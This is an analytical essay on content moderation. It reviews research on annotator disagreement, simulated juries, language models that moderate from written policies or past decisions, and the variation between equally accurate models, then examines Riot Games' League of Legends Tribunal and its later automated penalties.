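The 90% guarantee assumes that new messages resemble the labelled examples and that those examples are labelled correctly. If the labels come from a majority vote, the guarantee covers agreement with the majority but not with dissenters.

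*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) used scores from this method to compare four small language models with human annotators on four moderation datasets. All four models were less certain when annotators disagreed more, which supports using uncertainty to trigger review, as Villate-Castillo and others did in 2025. But the models sometimes chose a label that no annotator had given, and when they did, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones. Three of the datasets had only about six annotators per post, so another annotator might have chosen some of those labels. Still, a platform that reviews only uncertain cases would miss the labels that a model chose confidently but no annotator gave.

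### Who speaks for a group, and who picks the jury

Reserving seats by race or gender can imply that everyone in a group thinks alike. Gordon and colleagues reply that their system predicts individuals' judgments and shows how much a group's members differ. Suppose 60% of the targeted group and 20% of everyone else would call a comment toxic. On a jury with eight seats for the group and four for others, the expected number of "toxic" votes is 8 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.2, or 5.6 out of 12. Only about 29% of such juries would have a majority for "toxic". The first table gave the opposite result because it treated two people as if they spoke for the whole group. The reply is convincing if the operator looks at how results vary across juries, but someone who sees only the final verdict may still take it for the group's opinion.

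A harder problem is that each annotator gave only about 20 ratings, which reveal little about them, and the smallest groups are often the ones an operator most wants to hear from. The interface refuses a jury composition if too few people in the dataset fit it, and the researchers had to drop about 4% of the seats that moderators requested for this reason. If a jury multiplies a group's representation by 31.5, a few people's ratings carry a lot of weight. One remedy is to pool annotators who label alike. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports better results from one output per cluster than from one per person or from majority labels. Clustering gives each output more data, but it can also put a person with unusual views in the nearest larger cluster. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using predictions to find comments that a community should be asked to label further, not to replace asking.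 That seems right, particularly for small groups.

Choosing the jury also gives the operator power. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone who fills a jury with racists will get a racist classifier. They answer that using a majority vote also means selecting a jury, but without anyone noticing, and they want platforms to publish the jury's composition, let people test alternatives and hear objections. This would be an improvement, but it depends on companies volunteering the information. A company could also blame the jury for an unpopular decision even though the company had picked the jurors, written the seat descriptions and set the cut-off. Simulated jurors, unlike players on a human jury, cannot discuss a case, explain their votes or refuse to take part.

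The system must usually take a single action, even when it predicts conflicting opinions. A platform can respond to a divided jury with a milder sanction or human review, though the reviewer then has to decide the same contested question. These systems learned from people's opinions about toxicity, but the same methods would work with normative labels based on the platform's own rule. The jury's predictions would then show how far people disagree about applying the rule, and the platform could use persistent splits to identify which part of the rule to rewrite.

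## Audits of language models that moderate from a written policy

When a platform rewrites a disputed rule, a policy prompt lets it apply the new wording to the next message. Reddit has begun to work this way. According to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026), its Rules Hub uses AI to judge whether posts and comments violate the "intent" of a community's rules. Moderators choose whether the tool flags suspected violations or removes them automatically. Reddit tested it in more than 700 communities and planned a wider release later in 2026.

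### What the model receives and returns

Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), writing as researchers at Spotify, describe the method in *Policy-as-Prompt*. In their test, they gave the model a user's text, a list of categories with a description of each, and an instruction to sort the text into one category. They restricted its output to the names on the list, so it could not invent a category. In other designs, the model also gives a reason or a level of confidence. To apply a threshold, a platform can have the model state its confidence as a number or use the probability the model gave to each possible answer, though some providers hide these probabilities.

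A single badly chosen word in a policy prompt can affect every decision, whereas one annotator's misreading has little effect on a classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples. People can read a written policy, though, and a platform could publish it and let users object. But reading the policy does not show how the model will apply it. Testing that requires comparing the model's decisions with human labels on test messages, even if the platform no longer needs labels for training.

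Responsibility also becomes harder to trace. If a model mutes a player for a harmless joke, the cause may be the policy writer's wording, an engineer's formatting or the way the provider trained the model. Palla and colleagues recommend logging every change to a prompt and the reason for it. They also worry that companies will come to prefer rules that models process easily over rules that suit their communities. This is a prediction rather than a finding, but a company that measures its policy writers by the model's accuracy would push them to write rules that are easy for the model to process.

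One audit tested how much a policy's presentation matters by having GPT-4o-mini classify playlist requests from users of a music platform. Accuracy was highest when the policy was laid out in sections and bullet points, and lowest when it was wordy. Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with more concise phrasing, both produced 79% accuracy overall, but accuracy within each category differed between them, so the model must have given different verdicts on some requests.

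### Naming the rule that was broken

Community rules are often more specific than a general ban on abuse. *PluRule* (Kachwala and Tran, 2026) contains 13,371 violations of 2,885 rules from 1,989 Reddit communities in nine languages. A model must identify which of a community's rules a comment breaks, if any. Each violating comment is paired with a compliant one from the same discussion, so a system that always answers "no rules broken" is right half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, did only slightly better. Larger models and more context helped little, and models did better on common rules, such as those on civility and self-promotion.

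In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) report that GPT-5.2 was right 55% of the time without the surrounding discussion and 57.7% at best with it. Without the discussion, it named the right rule for 41% of violating comments and cleared 69% of compliant ones. At those rates, if 50 of a forum's 1,000 comments broke a rule, the model would name the right rule for about 20 of them and wrongly flag about 290 of the 950 compliant comments.

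The test may be somewhat unfair to the models. A comment counts as compliant if it did not break the same rule as its partner, but it could have broken another. If the labels are based on what moderators removed, they also reflect moderators' mistakes and the unwritten criteria that other researchers have found on Reddit. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.2's score is weak evidence about the best current models.

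Training on the task seems to help. In *Asking for It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026) trained small models to identify which rule a comment broke, using data from Reddit and from Lemmy, a network of independently run forums. The models outperformed earlier systems and worked on communities and rules they had not seen in training. They were not compared with GPT-5.2 on the same comments, so it is unclear whether they would beat it or had an easier test.

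### Instructions or examples

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* covers newer models. The researchers collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, including images, and labelled them by hand. They gave the models a policy of 177 rules in about 3,000 words. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers based the policy's details on those of Hive, whose software applies several of Bluesky's labels.

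On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 0.60, the open model Gemma 4 had 0.52, and GPT-5.6 had 0.41. Bluesky's own system, which combines software with human moderators, had 0.22. Only 27 of the posts were harmful, so the differences between the models are uncertain, but the gap between Gemini and Bluesky is too large to be due to chance.

Gemini found 67% of the harmful posts, but 45% of its flags were wrong. Bluesky's system found only 12% and made no false flags, although it flagged only about three posts. Which result is better for users depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A platform that considers wrongful sanctions much worse than missed violations could reasonably prefer Bluesky's system for automatic penalties and use Gemini to find posts for people to review.

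The researchers also tried replacing the detailed rules with past decisions, ten for each type of violation. With typical examples of each type, Gemini's F1 was 0.59, almost the same as with rules, but labelling cost 2.7 times as much. With the past cases most similar to the post under review, models flagged too many posts, especially as "rude".

The choice of cases probably contributed to this. All the similar cases were posts that Bluesky had labelled as violations, and the only harmless examples were ten posts unrelated to the one under review. A model given a crude joke alongside ten similar jokes that Bluesky labelled, and none that it left alone, has little basis for letting the joke pass. A useful collection of past cases therefore has to include borderline messages that moderators left up.

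When the researchers asked the models to cite the parts of the policy that supported each verdict, Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% of the 177 rules, and Qwen 3.5, another open model, never cited 47.5%. Both models left the same 40% uncited. Some of the uncited rules may not have applied, since the test used 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled, many of them for nudity or sexual content. Half the "rules" are general principles and guidelines on protected expression, which are rarely the most natural ones to cite against a particular post. Deleting the uncited rules and checking whether any verdicts changed would be a better test of whether the models ignored them.

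Models built for safety did worse than general ones. Llama Guard 4, which checks chatbot conversations against a fixed list of harms, had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts when it used its own list and 0.24 when it used Bluesky's policy. The general model it was built from scored 0.44. Training on a fixed list seems to have made Llama Guard 4 less able to follow a different policy.

### Definitions and reclaimed slurs

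Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether a better definition can correct a model's judgment. They compared four general language models, four moderation models and Perspective on the 300 posts of the IYKYK dataset, in which members of the targeted groups had judged whether slurs were reclaimed or derogatory.

The models agreed poorly with the annotators' majority label, with a kappa between −0.10 and 0.30. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation were more accurate than that, and only after the researchers added definitions. WildGuard, which was designed to check conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

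These results are weaker evidence against the models than they appear. The annotators hardly agreed with each other about reclamation either, so a randomly chosen member of the community might not have matched the majority label much better. The annotators also assumed that each author belonged to the group in question. The basic prompt did not give the models this information, which can determine whether a slur is an attack or a greeting.

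The fuller prompt told the models to make the same assumption. It also defined reclaimed and derogatory use and changed the model's role from moderation assistant to expert in sociolinguistics. The verdicts of GPT-4o and Gemma 2 moved closer to the annotators', but those of Llama 3 and WildChat, a smaller open model, moved further away. The researchers made all these changes together, so it is impossible to tell which helped or hurt.

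The written reasons changed more uniformly. Models began to repeat the definitions, using terms such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion". The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the fuller prompt, became the most distinctive term in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions affect models' justifications more than their decisions. They did not measure the two effects on a common scale, and a model that applied the definitions correctly would also repeat their words. Even so, platforms should not treat a reason that quotes the policy as proof that the model followed it.

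For ShieldGemma, a moderation model that accepts a written policy, the researchers made a simpler change, adding a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64. They attribute the gain to a uniform drop in the model's scores rather than to a better ability to tell reclaimed posts from derogatory ones. But in their results, the average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the model did separate the two slightly better.

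The general models in this audit were GPT-4o and three open models with seven to nine billion parameters, all about two years old. Current models may handle reclaimed language better, but an isolated post still doesn't show who wrote it. A platform would have to supply that information or send such posts to people who know the community.

### Rewording the prompt and swapping the answer letters

A model can also change its verdicts when the policy's meaning stays the same. For *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested a range of models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven public datasets. Each model answered (A) to flag an item or (B) to leave it alone. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of the harmful ones.

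Hu then varied the prompt for four models on three of the datasets. Rewording the instruction did not change whether a model's errors were mostly false alarms or mostly misses in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Swapping the two letters, so that (A) meant "do not flag", reversed the balance between the two kinds of error in four. The table gives the share of harmless items flagged, followed by the share of harmful items missed, for a dataset of everyday moral judgments.

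| Model | Original prompt | Reworded | Letters exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% / 0% | 93% / 3% | 42% / 17% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12% / 47% | 12% / 51% | 20% / 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26% / 6% | 30% / 6% | 4% / 46% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3% / 80% | 6% / 50% | 73% / 2% |

When the answer letters were swapped, OLMo went from missing most immoral acts to judging most harmless ones immoral. Hu attributes this to a bias in Gemma and OLMo, the two models whose errors reversed, but Llama's answers also depended heavily on the letters. Its false-alarm rate, averaged over the three datasets, fell from 88% to 37% after the swap, so much of its apparent strictness was a tendency to answer (A).

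Rewording also changed the results. It cut Llama's false alarms from 97% to 49% on harmless requests written to sound dangerous, although the model still erred on the strict side. A platform can check for this instability by running each test message with several wordings and both orders of letters before using a prompt on real people.

Hu did not run these checks on the newest model in the study, GPT-5.4-mini, which flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 19% of harmful ones. Even these rates could be too high for ordinary chat. If 5 messages in 100 are harmful, the model would wrongly flag about 9 and miss 1, for a total of 10 errors. A system that never flagged anything would make only 5. Using the model makes sense only if a missed violation is at least 2.3 times as bad as a false flag, since

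9.2 + 0.97r < 5r when r > 2.3,

where r is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false flag. Some of Hu's harmless items were chosen to look dangerous, so the model would probably make fewer false flags in a normal conversation.

The six open models were also overconfident, which matters if a platform reserves bans for verdicts above a certain probability. Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which converts a probability into log-odds, divides by a constant fitted to labelled examples, and converts the result back. The constant for Llama was 9. A probability of 99% has log-odds of ln(0.99/0.01), or 4.6, and dividing by 9 gives 0.51, which corresponds to a probability of about 62%. A platform with a ban threshold of 95% would therefore have banned the user on the uncorrected verdict but not on the corrected one.

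Temperature scaling does not change which verdicts the model is least sure of, so it cannot improve the choice of cases for human review. Sending the least confident half of verdicts to human reviewers reduced the error rate among the rest from 17% to 8% for Gemma, but only from 46% to 33% for Llama.

### Letting past decisions guide the model

A written rule may not make clear whether "uninstall, you're trash" is banter. Courts handle such gaps partly by looking at how they decided similar cases, and a moderation system can do something comparable. Software turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieves the past messages with the most similar embeddings. The model is then given those messages and the moderators' decisions on them.

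Mazzoni and Failla tested this with Jev and Laya, two models that read ordinary text but return only a choice, score or probability. Each model received a set of rules, either alone or with the five most similar past decisions. The figures show how often each model named the right rule or correctly found no violation.

| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, with precedents | Laya, rules only | Laya, with precedents |
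|---|---|---|---|---|
| PluRule, six large communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| PluRule, test set | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate-speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Precedents helped Jev in every test, by 12.35, 5.20 and 22.20 percentage points. Laya gained much less and lost a little in the large communities. On the PluRule test set, Jev with precedents was still slightly less accurate than GPT-5.2 without them.

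Once Jev had precedents, adding the text of the rules changed its accuracy by at most 1.4 points in any of the three tests, with the possible answers held constant. On the Facebook policy, Jev did slightly better when arbitrary codes replaced the names of the rules in the precedents. It seems to have matched new messages to old outcomes without needing the content of the rules. A platform that adds precedents to a policy prompt may therefore believe that it is enforcing the text when the model is mostly following earlier decisions.

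*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses past decisions as the only standard. The system, developed at the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, first uses a model to reduce a post to its main claim, its topic and the phrases most relevant to the rules. It then retrieves the 16 most similar posts from a library of past decisions. The new post receives the most common label among those that are similar enough to it. If none is similar enough, the post goes to a human reviewer.

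In this system, moderators respond to a policy change by relabeling the affected cases, without changing the models. The researchers tested it on 50,000 posts about antagonism between men and women, sorted into four levels of risk. A policy revision changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The system's average recall across the four levels fell from 83.9% to 82.8%, while that of a conventionally trained model fell from 76.6% to 65.6%. A mid-sized language model given only the policy text scored about 50% before the revision and 46% after it.

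The comparison with the trained model favours the voting system, which received the new labels when the trained model apparently did not. Because the revision changed a fifth of the answers, even a model that had learned the old policy perfectly would have been right only 80% of the time. The voting method needs less training but still requires a lot of labelling. If the revision also changed a fifth of the labels on the 40,000 posts available for the library, someone had to relabel about 8,000 of them.

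Voting also repeats old mistakes. Lu and colleagues warn that a label can win because it is common in the library, and that near-duplicates can multiply a single annotator's error. If moderators once wrongly muted ten players for almost identical uses of "ez", those ten cases could outvote six sound decisions the next time somebody typed it. A library of Reddit removals would also preserve some moderators' habit of deleting comments that mention them.

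Precedents give a punished user something specific to contest. The platform can show which earlier cases determined the verdict, and the user can point out that the players in those cases were strangers while the people in this conversation are friends. Mazzoni and Failla note that tracing decisions makes inherited bias visible but does not remove it. Someone still has to review the library of precedents and remove decisions the platform would no longer defend.

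### When equally accurate models disagree

Two models can be equally accurate and still punish different people. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained the same toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions whose accuracy was close to that of a published model. For about 30% of test messages, at least two versions gave opposite verdicts. In one dataset, the share was 38% for statements about race and 20% for misogynistic or misandrist ones.

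The 30% overstates the risk to any one user, because a message counts even if 34 versions agree and one dissents. Testing more versions can only raise the figure. A more informative measure is the chance that two randomly chosen versions disagree. If k of M versions flag a message, that chance is

2k(M − k) / (M(M − 1)).

The share of pairs of versions that disagree about a message is 5.7% when one of 35 versions dissents and 51% when they split 18–17. Gomez and colleagues say that disagreement was also high by this measure. Several of their datasets consist of messages designed to be hard for classifiers, so the versions would probably disagree less about ordinary chat. But they also disagreed about some messages on which human annotators were unanimous, so the ambiguity of the messages cannot explain all of the disagreement.

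These were small classifiers, but newer models disagree too. In the Bluesky study, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 had the same F1 on random posts and on posts that Bluesky had already labelled, but Gemma labelled some posts rude that Qwen labelled safe. When their verdicts differed, the models tended to cite different parts of the policy. Two of the researchers then reviewed the disagreements and agreed only weakly on which model had decided better (kappa = 0.27). On posts that one model labelled rude and the other safe, the researchers preferred the same decision just 40% of the time. In many of these cases, the policy probably did not determine which decision was correct.

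Even a single recent model can give different results from run to run. In the Xiaohongshu study, GPT-6.1 Sol summarised each post five times with the same prompt. The five most similar precedents changed between runs for 12% of the safe posts and 8% of the others. Most of those changes may not have altered the verdict, but some users' posts would have been compared with partly different precedents for reasons unrelated to their content.

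Gomez and colleagues compare such a system to a judge who flips a coin. The comparison is imperfect because a fixed classifier, unlike a coin, gives identical messages the same verdict. But if an equally accurate version would have allowed the message, the rule doesn't explain why the user lost access to chat. The researchers argue that this conflicts with the human-rights principle that restrictions on speech should follow from a rule. That principle mainly binds states, though laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act impose related duties on platforms.

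The user also cannot discover the problem, since that requires comparing several models. A written explanation from the model that made the decision will not reveal it, and an appeal to the same model will usually produce the same result. If many platforms buy moderation from one company, the same person may receive the same arbitrary verdict on all of them.

Human moderators disagree as well, so replacing the model with one person would not remove the arbitrariness. A platform can at least measure it by running several models, or several wordings of one policy, on the same messages. It could then impose automatic sanctions only when every run finds a violation, and send messages on which the runs disagree to human moderators. This would catch fewer violations automatically and would not correct mistakes that all the models share, but fewer people would be punished only because the platform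 chose one model or prompt over another.

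## Player reports, player juries and behaviour scores in games

In May 2011, Riot Games opened the Tribunal, where experienced players of its game *League of Legends* read the evidence against a reported player and voted to punish or pardon. The game pits two teams of five against each other for about half an hour. Teammates are often strangers, and one who gives up can make the other four lose. Riot later replaced the voters with software.

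### How a case reached a verdict

After a match, players could report each other under ten categories, such as verbal abuse, offensive language and intentional feeding (dying to the other team on purpose). Kwak, Blackburn and Han explain in *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games* (2015) that only players with more than a few hundred reports came before the Tribunal. Riot combined up to five of a player's reported matches, picked at random, into one case. Judges saw the chat logs, the scoreboard, the category of each report and any comments from the players who filed it, but no names.

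When the Tribunal launched, according to PC Gamer, judges had to be level 30, the game's highest level, and have no bans on their record. They had to spend at least a minute on each case and could take three a day. Kou and Nardi (2014), in *Governance in League of Legends*, describe looser limits later on, when judges needed to be only level 20 and could take 20 cases a day. Judges could skip a case but could not discuss it inside the Tribunal. Between 100 and 150 judges voted on each case, and if most voted to punish, Riot chose the penalty, from a one-day suspension for a first offence to a permanent ban.

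Riot also adjusted how votes became verdicts in *League of Legends*. In October 2012 it announced that innocent players were "very rarely banned" while toxic ones more often escaped punishment, so it had made the Tribunal's algorithms less lenient (post reproduced on the fan site Surrender at 20, 2012). Players voted on the cases, but Riot decided how to weigh wrongful sanctions against missed violations. The following March, Riot's lead designer of social systems, Jeffrey Lin, told players that the right question was "What is the acceptable error rate?" He conceded that some harmless players had received undeserved warnings or temporary bans, but said that none had been banned permanently (Khaw, 2013).

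### Why "punish" was the safe vote

Judges in the League of Legends Tribunal earned five influence points, a currency for buying characters in the game, when they voted with the majority. *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games* (Blackburn and Kwak, 2014) put the value at about two cents. Though tiny, the payment rewarded judges for guessing how others would vote. According to Engadget's *Over one percent of League of Legends players have been banned* (2011), 94% of players sent to the Tribunal were punished. If the rate per case was similar, a judge who always voted "punish" without reading the evidence would have earned about 94% of the available points. Reading it could add at most the remaining 6%, and a judge who found something that excused the player and voted accordingly would lose the reward unless most others voted the same way.

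Votes cast this way also make pardons harder to get. If a share g of judges always votes to punish, the rest can produce a majority for a pardon only if the share of them who favour it is greater than

1 / (2(1 − g)).

With g at 30%, about 71% of the judges who read the case must want to pardon the player.

Riot stopped the payments in autumn 2012. It said, in an announcement quoted in *New Tribunal Features* (Moobeat, 2012), that people who came only for the points tended to be the least accurate voters. If "accurate" meant agreeing with the verdict, and nearly all verdicts were guilty, people who always voted to punish should have been among the most accurate. Either the people who came for the points voted more or less at random, or Riot measured accuracy differently, or guilty verdicts were less common by then.

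Riot replaced the points with feedback on judges' accuracy and their longest run of correct verdicts, and planned a public ranking. In *Q&A with Riot's Jeffrey Lin, Ph.D* (Cummings, 2013), Lin said that the number of voters fell by 10% during 30 days without payment and rose by 99% after the new feedback appeared. People evidently did not need the two-cent payment to take part. But the new system still rewarded them for predicting the majority, with status instead of currency.

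The choice of cases also favoured punishment. A high rate of punishment was likely anyway, because hundreds of reports are real evidence against a player. But judges never saw ordinary matches for comparison, and when Lin explained why Riot had closed the Tribunal, he said that seeing only bad behaviour had biased them towards punishing. Riot could have measured this bias by secretly including matches of players whom nobody had reported and counting the guilty verdicts. Lin's other reasons, according to Kotaku Australia, were that the process was slow and available only in English. The language claim is puzzling, because Korea had a Tribunal from November 2012 and most of the chat in its cases was in Korean.

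### How often judges pardoned

Kwak and colleagues collected every case they could find in three regions up to April 2013. Judges pardoned 19.1% of players in North America, 14.0% in Western Europe and 15.0% in Korea, and about 16% overall.

Other counts differ widely. *Tribunal Celebrates 1 Year Anniversary* (Mowen, 2012) quotes a Riot statement that only 51% of cases had ended in a guilty verdict by May 2012. Mowen suggested that the system had become fairer since the 94% figure five months earlier, or that players had started to behave. But the earlier figure counted players and the later one counted cases, and a player with several cases has more chances to be found guilty. That is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since a player with an independent 51% chance of a guilty verdict in each case would need four cases to have a 94% chance of at least one. KitGuru's *Less than 10 per cent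 of LoL tribunal cases end in pardon* reports a later count by a Reddit user, who found guilty verdicts in 92.7% of the last 100,000 North American cases before the Tribunal closed, so pardons seem to have become rarer.

Kwak and colleagues interpret a pardon to mean that the people in the match perceived the conduct as toxic and the judges did not. That is true of some cases, but judges saw at most five matches out of dozens, and no chat from the lobbies before and after them. Some pardoned players may have done exactly what others reported, where the judges could not see it.

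Judgments also varied by region. Judges pardoned 17.1% of reports of abusive language in Korea, 14.3% in North America and 9.7% in Western Europe. Korean judges were harsher on players who deliberately helped the other team. An "overwhelming majority" voted to punish in 48% of these reports, compared with 27% in North America and 24% in Western Europe. The researchers had predicted this pattern on the basis that Korean gaming culture puts the group's success first and is hostile to its weakest player. However, the Korean Tribunal opened after Riot had ended the payments and made its algorithms less lenient, which could explain some of the severity towards sabotage, but hardly the greater tolerance of abuse.

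Lin also said that the Tribunal and Riot's own staff agreed on about 80% of cases, and that the staff were stricter, according to Cummings (2013), in *GDC*. How good that agreement rate is depends on which cases the staff reviewed. Suppose they reviewed a random sample in which the Tribunal had punished 84% of players and the staff would have punished 90%. The two would then agree on 77% of cases by chance (0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.10), and 80% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.12. If the sample had equal numbers of guilty and innocent players, 80% agreement would be much more impressive.

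### Vague rules and the norms players wrote themselves

Riot's code of conduct told players to "Support Your Team" and to show grace in defeat. One player told Kou and Nardi that rules like these let people report almost anything. The vagueness was partly deliberate. A Tribunal designer told them that Riot used it to learn what behaviour players considered appropriate.

Kou and Nardi studied the game from October 2011 to December 2013, interviewing 37 players, 11 of whom had served as judges. Kou also judged more than 1,200 cases. They found that players worked out the missing definitions on Riot's forums. In one thread, players debated whether it was acceptable to leave a match after two teammates had left. In another, a new judge asked why anyone would report "gg noobs" ("good game, beginners"), and others answered that it was like kicking someone who was down. Players also wrote their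 own guidelines. In an early draft, they defined offensive language by its effect on others, but in the final version they described some words as unwelcome in any context.

One player downloaded cases and calculated how often judges had punished players who used particular words. The punishment rate was 62% in cases without "noob", about 75% in cases with one to eight uses, and about 85% in cases with nine or more. Riot's rules did not mention the word, but anyone who read the thread could learn that using it was risky. The figures do not show that "noob" caused the punishments, since players who used it often probably also typed other things that judges would punish.

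Kou and Nardi conclude that rules and norms had merged into a "hybrid system", which players regarded as their own. "Riot doesn't own the Tribunal, the players do," one player said. The interviews support this as a description of how participants felt, but Kou and Nardi recruited people through matches, acquaintances and Riot's forum, which would tend to miss players who had left in anger. Later interviews with banned players provide a better test.

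The examples also show that Riot, rather than the players' jury, had the final say. One player complained on the forum about a suspension due to end that month. A Riot employee reviewed the account, listed offences such as posting links to pornography, and closed it permanently. Another player had kept their abuse to the lobby chat, where judges could not see it, but an employee found it and upheld the ban. Both decisions may well have been right.

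### What a classifier learned from the verdicts

Blackburn and Kwak tested whether software could predict the Tribunal's decisions. They extracted several hundred features from the same archive of 1.46 million cases, which contained almost 11 million reports. The features covered how everyone had played, who had reported whom and what players had typed. They measured the tone of chat with a list of English words that people had rated from unpleasant to pleasant. They then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

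Models that used only the play data, only the reports or only the chat each had an AUC of about 0.72, and the full model had 0.80. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases rather than how often its verdicts are right, so the score doesn't support the researchers' description of the model as telling guilty from innocent behaviour about 80% of the time. Choosing "punish" in every case would have been right for 81% of the North American cases, but would have had an AUC of 0.5.

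They also argue that their classifier could replace the voters "with no real sacrifice in accuracy", because the Tribunal agreed with Riot's staff about 80% of the time. This compares an AUC with a rate of agreement. It also mixes two standards, because they tested the classifier against the Tribunal's verdicts and never against the staff's decisions. If a classifier matched 80% of Tribunal verdicts and its errors were independent of the Tribunal's, it would match only about 68% of the staff's decisions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

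The most informative features in the full model were the tone of the accused player's messages, how many teammates had reported them for verbal abuse, and how many messages they had sent in the matches concerned. Average tone differed only slightly, at 5.73 for punished players and 5.78 for pardoned players on a scale from 1 to 9. The number of reports is harder to interpret. More teammates may report a player when the conduct is worse, but judges could also see how many had complained and may have deferred to them. If so, a classifier trained on the verdicts would learn that deference too.

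The classifier was best at finding cases in which an overwhelming majority voted to pardon, with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.75 for overwhelming votes to punish. Riot automated the punishments, whereas a cautious company could have used the classifier to clear people quickly and left the remaining cases to human judges.

### Riot's figures on reform

Lin's team found that consistently toxic players, about 1% of the total, produced only about 5% of the toxicity. Most of it came from ordinary players having a bad day, so Riot tried to change behaviour as well as remove the worst offenders. It began sending punished players "reform cards" showing the messages and actions that had led to the penalty. Later, software imposed penalties within minutes. *Can a Video Game Company Tame Toxic Behavior?*, a 2016 *Nature* article reprinted in *Scientific American*, reports the best-known results.

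| Change | Result | Comparison | Who published it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reform cards | 7.8% more players improved | Not stated; Riot sent cards to everyone it banned | Lin, in the 2013 interview |
| Reform cards | 70% did nothing to earn another penalty in three months | 50% of players told only the type of offence; no mention of random assignment | Lin, in the 2016 article |
| Automated feedback within 5 to 10 minutes | "Reform rate" of 92% | The earlier rates; no control group described | Lin, in the 2016 article |

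Every figure comes from Riot, through an employee whose job was to reduce toxicity. The two results for reform cards also differ. In one, the share of players who stayed out of trouble rose from 50% to 70%, a relative increase of 40%, while the other reports an improvement of 7.8%. Perhaps Riot measured improvement differently, or changed the cards in between. Explanations plausibly help, because people who do not know why they were punished can hardly correct their behaviour, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

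The 92% reform rate is weaker evidence, because automation may also have changed who was punished. The Tribunal judged people with hundreds of reports, while software can penalise somebody for one bad evening. Suppose that feedback has no effect, and that 98% of occasional offenders and 50% of persistent ones stay out of trouble for three months regardless. A system that punishes only persistent offenders will have a reform rate of 50%. If seven in eight of the people punished are occasional offenders, the rate will be 92%. Riot could have measured the effect of speed by delaying the message for a random half of the people its software had flagged.

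The reform rate also depends on what the software detects. Players who learn to phrase abuse so that the software misses it count as reformed, and so may players who continue on another account. MCV's *Incidences of homophobia, sexism and racism in League of Legends have fallen* quotes an article by Lin, which said that 91.6% of negative players "never commit another offense" after one penalty. A three-month follow-up cannot show whether players reoffend later.

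Riot did run controlled experiments on other interventions. It showed players short tips in 216 combinations of wording, colour and timing, and compared their behaviour with that of players who saw none. A red warning that teammates play worse after harassment reduced offensive language by 11% and verbal abuse by 6.2%. These modest effects are more credible than the reform rates. However, at the usual 5% significance level, about 11 of the 216 combinations would seem to work by chance on any one outcome, and Riot released only a few of the results.

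By 2022, the company sounded less confident. GamesRadar+'s *League of Legends outlines new measures to improve player behavior* reports that Hana Dinh, its product lead for behavioural systems, acknowledged that many players had been disappointed by a "lack of progress" over the previous few years.

### Riot's present system

Riot still believes that most disruption comes from ordinary players. According to Simulation Daily, the game's lead gameplay designer, Matt Leung-Harrison, in 2025 attributed 95% of it to people whose behaviour is generally positive or neutral, the same share that Lin's figures imply. Riot intends to give repeat offenders an extended and "typically permanent vacation from the game", according to a statement reproduced in Twogpedia's *Riot Games Reveals Details of Punishment System*. In the same statement, Riot concedes that banned players can sometimes switch to other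 accounts, buy new ones or borrow them from friends. In its 2025 */dev* post on bots and boosters, Riot promised more ways to deal with people who create accounts to avoid penalties. Until those work, a fall in repeat offences per account will overstate the fall per person.

Penalties for speech have become harsher. Starting with patch 26.5 in early 2026, severely abusive chat could get a player banned from playing, not just from chatting, according to Riot Games' */dev* post on the change. Players must "play with respect or play something else". Earlier chat penalties let people keep playing while they cooled off, so a wrongful sanction can now do more harm.

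Riot has moved even faster against players who lose on purpose or sabotage their team. Smith (2026), in *Riot is quietly rewriting how League handles trolls*, reports that daily bans for this have increased tenfold since patch 25.9, and that Riot claims its new detection system is 99.95% accurate. If that is the share of bans that were correct, one ban in 2,000 is a mistake. If it is the share of correct decisions about everyone the system checks, a much larger share of bans could be mistakes. Suppose 1,000 of every million performances are deliberate sabotage. A system that banned nobody would be 99.9% accurate, and one with 99.95% accuracy could catch all 1,000 saboteurs but also ban 500 innocent players. Intent is also hard to verify, because a player who dies 15 times in a match may be sabotaging the team or just playing badly.

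GRYOnline.pl's *Graczy LoL Classic zaczęły dopadać absurdalne bany, a moderacja nie widzi problemu* reported that in July 2026 many people testing League Classic, an older version of the game, received bans although they had done nothing wrong. The Polish site's headline quotes an explanation that this happens when an old game runs with new systems. If the software had learned normal play from the current game, it could easily have mistaken the ordinary tactics of an older one for sabotage.

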